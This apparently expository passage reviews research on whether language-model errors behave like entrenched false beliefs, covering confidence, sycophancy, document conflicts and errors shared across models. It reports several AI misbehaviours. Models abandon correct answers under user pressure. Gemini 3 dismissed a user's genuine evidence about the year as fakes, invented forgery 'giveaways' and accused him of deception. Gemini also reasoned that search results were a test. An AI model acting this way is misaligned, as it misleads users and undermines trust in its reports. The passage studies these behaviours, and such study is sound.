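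| Model | Retrieval: confident errors | Retrieval: ordinary errors | Voting: confident errors | Voting: ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −65% | −68% | −41% | −65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −68% | −69% | −58% | −75% |
| Mistral 7B | −72% | −55% | −66% | −76% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | −30% | −72% |

Retrieval reduced confident errors about as much as ordinary ones in two models, and considerably more in Mistral, so high confidence did not mean resistance to evidence. Xu and colleagues call the confident errors "delusions" and describe delusions as persisting despite counterevidence, but in this respect the errors do not resemble clinical delusions.

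The experiment is a fairly easy test because the model received the passages with the question, so it never had to retract an answer it had already defended. The figures also compare totals before and after, rather than following individual errors. Even so, an error that disappears when the model reads a relevant passage is easy to correct, whatever its confidence score.

Voting, by contrast, removed a smaller share of the confident errors than of the other errors in all four models, and the gap was largest for GPT-3.5. An error survives the vote only if another model makes the same one, so models must have shared the confident errors more often. This fits the experiment with concentrated wrong answers. If a mistake is common in the text that several developers train on, their models may all learn it with some confidence. Voting also discards correct answers that other models miss. When all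 three of the other models had to agree, the Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 69% to 31%.

Confidence picked out a group of errors that other models often made too. A shared error may be learned and lasting, but these experiments did not test whether the errors recurred when the prompts were reworded.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model can also be confident in an error that it makes only in certain settings. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They began with questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. They then asked the same questions in two slightly different settings. In one, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking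 a test they only needed to pass, and the prompt contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold.

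In the child setting, for example, the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions said that J.K. Rowling had published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with a probability of 0.99, though it had previously named the publisher, Scholastic. This training seems to make confidence less informative. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

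In one of the Mistral experiments, an answer needed a probability of only 0.5 to count as "certain", and the paper's examples of certain errors include one at 0.31. It is also doubtful that all of these answers were wrong. The answer at 0.31 gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, which is better than the answer key's "biodiversity". Another model named Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The answer key had June Lockhart, from the original series, but Parker played the part in the remake. The researchers filtered out many correct answers that were worded differently from the key, but evidently not all of them.

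To check that the certain errors were not random noise, Simhi and colleagues measured how much these errors overlapped between the two settings. They divided the number of questions the model got wrong with certainty in both settings by the number it got wrong with certainty in at least one. If each setting produced 40 such errors and 20 were on the same questions, the overlap would be 20/60, or 33%. When certainty was measured by token probability, they found an overlap of between 18% and 36%, while random groups of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 13%.

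That is well above chance, but random groups are a weak baseline. The least certain errors in each setting also recurred, though somewhat less, with overlaps of 10% to 29%. For the original Mistral on Natural Questions, the overlap was 35% for certain errors and 29% for the least certain ones. The difference was larger in the instruction-trained version, at 31% against 16%.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the work with 56 prompts that were more natural, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were certain, depending on the model and the measure. Asking for truthfulness could itself produce an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally said that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but said it was the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

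This follow-up also used *steering* to test whether the models contained the correct answers to questions they got wrong. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to shift them from the pattern typical of wrong answers towards the pattern typical of right ones. It supplies no facts, so it should help only when the model already contains the answer. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Most errors in both groups remained, but the difference supports the claim that the errors on known questions were not simply due to missing knowledge.

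These are convincing examples of high confidence without an entrenched belief. A model that gives the right answer six times in a row, and a wrong one when a child asks, does not have an entrenched belief in the wrong answer. A tester who asked the question only in the child's voice and looked only at the confidence score could easily mistake the slip for an entrenched false belief.

### Newer models

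The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have tested parts of the pattern on newer models, but with different definitions of a confident error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on difficult science questions with four options each. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. In 77% of the results for the full GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was about as accurate. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence.

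Many of GPT-4.1's confident errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though their prompts differed. This is better evidence that the errors are fixed than agreement within one set of samples, although a typical question had only two or three participants. Shuffling the options also showed that part of the agreement came from their position in the list.

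Ding also compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 of the questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with accuracy was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to show which was best.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on errors that models make despite knowing the facts. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist and offered two names. Most of the description fitted both, but one detail ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a theoretical physicist fitted both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it added that the person had never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models whether each candidate had won the prize.

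With little reasoning, GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong person on 8% of the questions for which it had learned both facts, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so on 34%. With more reasoning, both rates fell to 6%.

The models stated lower confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but the difference was often small. The table gives the average stated confidence, out of 100, for the settings with more reasoning and for DeepSeek's version without it.

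| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 93 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 85 | 85 |

Stated confidence therefore carries some information in most of these models, a more favourable result than the one for the seven frontier models. But no common threshold would work, because the scale differs so much between models that Gemini stated higher confidence in its wrong answers than Claude did in its right ones.

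When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the errors almost disappeared. The highest error rate for any model was 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The task was much easier because the profiles contained the deciding fact. Still, the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' retrieval experiment. In both, models stopped giving answers they had rated highly once they were given the relevant facts.

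### Confidence compared with persistence

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they sorted errors by persistence before looking at confidence. They separated errors that no rewording of the question corrected from those that at least one rewording did, then ran existing detection methods on the original questions. Seven of the methods used some form of uncertainty to score each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be false.

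If models were more confident in their persistent errors, the methods should have scored those errors as less suspicious. When models were not invited to say "I don't know", the persistent errors instead had a higher average score than the correctable ones, 0.54 against 0.43, and the methods missed about a third of each kind. When the instructions did allow "I don't know", few persistent errors remained. Their average score was the same as that of the correctable errors, 0.42, but the methods missed half of them, compared with 36% of the correctable ones.

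The methods varied widely, so these averages are rough, and a persistent error here may not be the same wrong answer each time. But the comparison suggests that allowing a model to answer "I don't know" is a better way to use its confidence than setting a threshold on a single score. This option removed most of the guesses, and the remaining answers were more likely to include lasting errors.

Methods that examined the model's activations were best at detecting the persistent errors, and stated confidence was worst. Simhi and colleagues' follow-up likewise found that probes handled errors the model made with high certainty better than confidence-based methods did. Correcting persistent errors was harder than detecting them. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, and other methods corrected hardly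 any. Retrieval did far better against the confident errors in Xu and colleagues' study. The methods and questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to equate confident errors with persistent ones.

Low confidence is easier to interpret than high confidence, at least when confidence is measured by agreement among a model's answers. If the answers scatter over several meanings, none of them is entrenched. If the model gives one false answer with high confidence, it may have learned the falsehood, or the prompt may have caused the error, as with the child's question about *Harry Potter*. A more precise confidence score would not distinguish these cases, but asking the question in a different voice might.

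## Does the false claim survive good evidence against it?

Resistance to counterevidence is the most important criterion for calling a false belief entrenched. The DSM-5-TR definition of a delusion also requires that conflicting evidence does not change the belief. A confidence score does not measure this resistance, because it describes an answer before anyone has challenged it.

Counting how often a model changes its answer does not reliably show whether a false claim survives good evidence. The model may drop the claim when a user objects because it is deferring to the user, whatever the evidence, or keep the claim because it has good reason to distrust the source.

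### Evidence or pressure?

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged four small open models in two ways. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as something the user thought. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

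| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more readily than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence, while Qwen3 did the reverse. Looking only at how often the Llama models changed their answers could therefore make them seem more responsive to evidence than they were.

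The notes corrected 59% to 68% of wrong answers on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, but only 7% to 17% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. We would expect this pattern if the misconceptions were entrenched and the errors about obscure subjects were guesses. But the notes also differed. Each PopQA note was the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on the subject. TruthfulQA supplied only a link, so the researchers had to build a note from the page, and some of these notes may not have addressed the misconception directly.

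Pressure and evidence are also hard to separate, because a user's opinion is itself weak evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with the user, is partly a mistake about how strong such evidence is. They took exam-style questions that two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right.

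The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

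Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. Flattery should be less common when the user can't see it, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The models could still have been deferring to the user, since training may have rewarded agreement so often that one sentence about the audience did not undo it. They also followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user had some influence beyond the content of the claim.

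### Designing a fair test

A good test has to vary pressure and evidence separately. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives a model the same wrong answer in five ways, including as a bare statement, as the user's own belief and as the view of everyone the user has consulted, so any difference in the results must come from the framing. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tests pressure against evidence. In one of its examples, a user who claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate asserts that a universal basic income would reduce poverty, and some versions include a text with evidence against this. To pass, the model has to follow the evidence instead of agreeing with the user.

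For a suspected entrenched belief, a tester could combine these ideas in a series of challenges, each in a new conversation.

| Challenge to the false claim | What a change of answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same question again, with no challenge | The answer varies by chance |
| "Are you sure?" | The model defers to doubt |
| The user states the right answer without support | The model defers, or trusts the user |
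| An unknown source gives reasons for the right answer | Weak evidence is enough |
| A reliable source gives the same reasons | The claim is open to correction |

The comparison between rows matters more than any single result. If a model drops a claim in 45% of trials when a reliable source contradicts it, but also in 40% of trials when the user only asks whether the model is sure, the evidence has little effect beyond that of the question.

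Researchers should also challenge true claims that the model states just as consistently, using forged evidence of similar quality. Suppose a model keeps a false claim in 80% of trials when shown a reliable source that contradicts it. If it also keeps true claims in 80% of trials against equally convincing forgeries, it is probably reluctant to accept documents in general. If it keeps the true claims in only 30%, the false claim is unusually resistant to evidence. Ma and colleagues' experiment does not allow this comparison, because they applied pressure only to right answers and supplied evidence only for wrong ones.

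### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how far models' changes of mind depart from what the evidence justifies. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could control whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 variations.

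With two options and an adviser of known accuracy, probability theory fixes the right response. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its new confidence *p*′ should satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

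When the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it, opposing advice moved the model's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have. Supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have, so the model was not simply following whatever it read. The table shows how confident the model had to be before it kept its answer more often than not.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence needed by a rational reasoner | Confidence Gemma needed |
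|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The 50% row is the most telling because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so any effect of the advice is closer to pressure than to evidence. Part of the switching was due to chance, because the model answered again at a temperature of 1 without seeing its earlier answer.

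Gemma changed its answer much less often when its first answer was visible. When given opposing advice, it changed its answer in 39% of trials with the first answer visible and 85% with it hidden. Across all conditions, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

To check whether the model was simply copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was still processing the question. In another experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model less likely to change it: it did so in 33% of trials with the answer visible and 31%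 with it hidden.

A model can therefore defend an answer partly because the answer appears as its own in the conversation. A guess could look like an entrenched belief if the tester challenges it in the conversation where the model made it. Presenting the claim as another model's answer would remove this effect. If the model still defended the claim, its defense would be more likely to come from its weights.

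### When a document contradicts the model

Outside the laboratory, counterevidence usually reaches a model as a document, and researchers have long disagreed about how models respond. In one study, models kept the answer from their training about 47% of the time. In another, they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the documents. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent text written to support the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly.

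The new experiments paired each of 450 PopQA questions with a sentence that stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Some conversations contained only the sentence and the question. In others, the model answered the question before it saw the sentence. In a smaller experiment, the instructions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer about the most popular subjects.

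| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 39% |

The last column covers only 33 questions per model, but the differences are very large. Claude almost always repeated the wrong answer when it saw only the document, but never did when told to rely on its own knowledge, so it had evidently not lost that knowledge. When a document comes just before a question, a model may treat the question as a request to report what the document says.

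This makes it risky to infer what a model believes from the answers it gives with a document in front of it. That includes the retrieval experiment in which most of the confident errors described by Xu and colleagues disappeared, since the models may have reported what was in the passages without changing their beliefs. A better test would be to ask the model whether the document or its own prior knowledge is more likely to be right.

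Well-known facts were harder to overturn. Once Claude had given its own answer, it adopted the document's wrong answer for 95% of the least popular subjects and 72% of the most popular. A false claim that a model learned from many texts might be similarly hard to overturn, while a guess should be easy to correct. However, Jeripity Venkata measured how popular each subject was on Wikipedia, which is a poor guide to how often a model had read a particular falsehood.

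The study also compared right and wrong answers, after reminding each model of its earlier answer. Llama adopted the document's answer for 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference. On average, wrong answers were therefore no harder to change than right ones, probably because many were guesses. That average could still hide a few entrenched errors.

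Some corrections do fail repeatedly. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resisted feedback even after several chances to use it, and that changing how the researchers sampled answers helped but did not solve the problem.

### Can a model talk itself into a claim?

A model that reasons at length before answering could weigh both sides, or it could keep finding support for what it already thought. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure the second tendency without knowing the right answer. The measure relies on the principle that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs.

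Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and a new poll is due tomorrow. She thinks there is a 60% chance of a good poll, which would raise her estimate to 90%, and a 40% chance of a bad one, which would lower it to 40%. Her expected estimate tomorrow is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%, the same as today. If she expected the poll to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. Statisticians call this equality between her current estimate and her expected future estimate the *martingale property*.

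The score tests the property over many questions. If *b*ᵢ is the model's belief on question *i* before reasoning and Δ*b*ᵢ is the change during reasoning, the score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}$$

The bars denote averages. Say a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, so *M* is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. Each belief has moved further in the direction it already leaned. For a rational reasoner, the score should be close to zero over many questions.

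He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning step by step and assigned a probability after each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Models with higher scores on the forecasting questions tended to forecast less accurately.

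Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced the effect. None of the debate scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero. This is consistent with one-sided reasoning causing the effect, because a debate puts arguments for both sides in the text.

All three negative scores for models reasoning alone came from paper decisions in which the researchers had told the model to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the highest scores. The judging model, GPT-4o, also gave its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how persuasive it found the text rather than what the reasoning model believed.

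A more basic problem with using the score to find delusion-like beliefs is that it detects beliefs that grow stronger without good reason, not beliefs that fail to change when they should. A model that never changed its mind would have a change of zero on every question, so it would score zero, the same as a perfectly rational model. The score also describes a set of questions, so it can't identify which claim is entrenched. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the models' internal reasoning, not their response to outside evidence.

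### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting good evidence concerns the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of deceiving it.

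As proof, Karpathy uploaded press articles, pictures and the results of a Google search. The model replied that these were AI-generated fakes and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and found they were real. It wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) also reports that other users had similar arguments with language models, for instance about who led a country.

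Search did not always resolve a model's doubts so completely. In February 2026, a user who worked with several models described what Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning when search was on. Asked who led the US Department of War, it gave the right name, but wrote in its reasoning that the 2026 news reports suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it wrote that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it, then decided to answer as if they were real. The user found its final answers nearly always reasonable.

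Gemini gave the correct answer even though, in its reasoning, it rejected the evidence for that answer. A tester who read only the answers would have recorded a successful correction. This pattern is the reverse of double bookkeeping, in which patients assert a delusion but act as if it were false.

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* measures what it calls "date confusion" with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, counting how often Gemini expresses doubt about the year in its reasoning or its answer. The team trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses from different models to the same 10,000 prompts. The date confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from other developers' models.

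Most of the effect came from 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with another model's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that doubting the date fits the rest of Gemini's learned character, so the doubt returns unless training supplies a different example. Old training data alone can't explain the disbelief, because every model's data end at some point. A reader who ran a quick test reported in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that Google's open Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than a Qwen model did.

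Some of the model's suspicion was reasonable, because users do try to fool models and a model without search can't check what they upload. How much the articles should change its estimate of the year depends on their source. Suppose the model starts with a 5% chance that it is 2025. It estimates that a user would show it articles indicating that it is 2025 with a probability of 0.9 if that were true, and 0.3 as a trick if it were 2024. Seeing the articles should then raise its estimate only to about 14%. More articles from the same user would add little, since a user who can forge one can forge several. If the model's own search tool would return such articles with a probability of 0.9 in 2025 but only 0.01 in 2024, finding them by searching should raise the estimate to about 83%.

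On this account, the model was right to trust its own search more than Karpathy's uploads, but wrong to start at 5%. Developers release a model months after its training data end, and people use it for months more, so a model should expect the current date to be well after the last events it has read about. If it had started at 50%, Karpathy's articles would have raised its estimate to 75%.

Caution would explain a reply that the images might be fake, but it doesn't explain why the model claimed to see "dead giveaways" of forgery in real ones. This resembles a secondary confabulation, because the invented detail protects the original claim.

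Disorientation is the closest clinical comparison. The year 2024 had once been correct, just as Schnider's retired psychiatrist had once had patients to see. But she kept her belief despite the evidence around her, whereas Gemini dropped the claim in a single step when the evidence came through a channel it treated as reliable. The claim therefore didn't meet the test for a delusion in that conversation, although the February reports suggest that it could come back and sometimes survive a search.

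To help judge how reasonable the suspicion was, testers could add a control by showing the model forged articles dated 2031 alongside real ones from 2025. A model that dismissed both would not be assessing the evidence, and one that accepted both would be gullible.

In the same comment, the reader mentions a case that looks more like a delusion of persecution. In AI Village, a public project in which AI agents carry out tasks on computers, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "irrefutable proof" of a hostile adversary manipulating its environment. The reader doesn't report whether anyone presented evidence against this claim, so the case doesn't show whether the claim would survive it.

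### Firmness and openness

A model that accepted every correction would have accepted Karpathy's, but it would also accept a lie about the date. In one example from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model repeated claims from a forum joke and a satirical article even though it had the knowledge to reject them. Making models harder to persuade would protect them from such material, but could also make them slower to accept true corrections.

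Shapira and colleagues measured this trade-off. In half of their questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim in the prompt was correct, so a model that refused to change stayed wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the claim came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was firmer but less discriminating, because a reliable source raised its rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

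Opus 5 may just have been more confident in its first answers. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without instructions not to give in to the user. The instructions did not mention other sources, but with them the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources.

Yielding to users and accepting corrections from credible sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen only for their role in yielding to users. The models then yielded less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities stayed about the same. When the researchers instead selected weights for their role in following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the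 weights, so the two behaviours share some weights but far from all.

Ma and colleagues found that training can make the trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting good evidence severe. When they trained Llama 3.1 to keep correct answers under pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in 33 percentage points less often, but its rate of accepting good evidence fell by 54 points. On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 42 points and increased acceptance of good evidence by 10. Training for both goals at once improved both on three of the four question sets for Llama 3.1, but on only one of the four for Qwen3, which was the hardest model to sway before training. The two goals therefore often conflict in current models, but training can sometimes improve both.

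*Don't Pick a Winner* argues against deciding in advance whether a document or the model's own knowledge should prevail. It proposes that the model report both answers and then commit to one. In Karpathy's conversation, Gemini could have replied that its training suggested 2024, that his articles pointed to 2025, and that it couldn't check them without a search tool.

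## Does it matter who else holds the false belief?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. This is a common misconception. If a model repeated it in every conversation, with high confidence, and kept it when shown good evidence against it, the claim would meet the other three criteria. But under the older DSM definition, a person who believed the same thing would not be delusional, because so many other people believe it too.

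This exemption makes sense because someone who picks up a falsehood from family and friends has learned it in the ordinary way, so the belief is not evidence of a disorder. But psychiatrists have not always exempted shared beliefs. As Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda (2020) point out in *Couldn't Delusion be a Cultural Phenomenon?*, nineteenth-century European psychiatry had the concept of *folie à plusieurs*, a delusion that several people share.

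### What is a model's community?

A model has no family or neighbours, but three groups could take their place. The first is the people who wrote the text it learned from. The second is its users, who rely on its answers, and experts on the subject, who can judge them. The third is other models, which resemble it most closely because developers train them in similar ways on similar text.

In the table, the exemption applies to the knuckle claim and to an invented software package. Programmers install ready-made packages by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found 104 nonexistent package names that all five tested models had suggested.

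| Community | Knuckle-cracking causes arthritis | A package that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the training text | Many believe it: exempt | Few if any believe in it: not exempt |
| Ordinary users | Many believe it: exempt | Most have never heard of it: not exempt |
| Experts | Doctors reject it: not exempt | Programmers can check that it is missing: not exempt |
| Other models | Depends on which models one asks | All five suggest it: exempt |

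The writers of the training text don't share a single culture either. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of questions about local culture, reports that models most often fail by naming the wrong cultural symbol, often one that is better known globally. Local people would reject such an answer, even if it seemed right to most of the writers of the training text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about 300 writing systems and found that their answers departed from the true proportions in almost the same directions. The study attributes this to the web text that all four learned from.

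### Falsehoods that models learn from people

Lin and colleagues introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that a model's training text makes likely. They contrasted it with errors that come from learning too little, such as GPT-3 giving the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 (the right answer is 152,643). A larger model should make fewer such errors, but it may produce more imitative falsehoods because it is better at predicting human writing, including the misconceptions in it.

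To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models generally did worst, and the largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

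The scoring explains part of this trend. "No comment" counted as truthful, and the smaller models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow non-answers.

The questions might also have been unfair to GPT-3, because the researchers had dropped many that it answered correctly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on the altered questions. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores, and models that had played no part in the selection showed the same trend as GPT-3. Learned misconceptions are therefore the best explanation for many of the errors.

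The models in the main experiment date from 2021 or earlier, and most had learned only to continue text. Lin and colleagues reported that models with newer training methods, or with access to the web, did better, though still much worse than the person. Scores for current models are harder to interpret because the models may have memorised the answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that the questions have leaked into training data.

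Another problem, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), is that the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones, so a classifier can partly separate them by style alone. The original researchers have since released a corrected set, which *DISCO* (2025) describes as 791 questions with one true and one false option each. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) goes further and rewrites answers to remove stylistic cues, for example by adding hedges and negations to the false ones.

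### Do different models make the same errors?

If models learn falsehoods from the same text, they should often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

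| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and people would probably favour it too.

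Ding used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's preference for certain option letters. When GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models missed the same science questions, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Both models in a pair were usually confident in these answers. However, each pair missed only 12 to 15 of the same questions, a few of the official answers may be wrong, and the result for the most capable Claude model was not statistically significant.

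The overlap was greater on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models from different developers can share errors as much as models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. On one set of replies, the correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation between leading models and weaker open ones was only 0.07.

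How often two models accept the same false claim also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure rises to 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%.

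Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe to read whether 15 open models treated claims as true, and those two correlations are their averages for pairs of models within a family and across families. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted by less than one percentage point, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose slightly.

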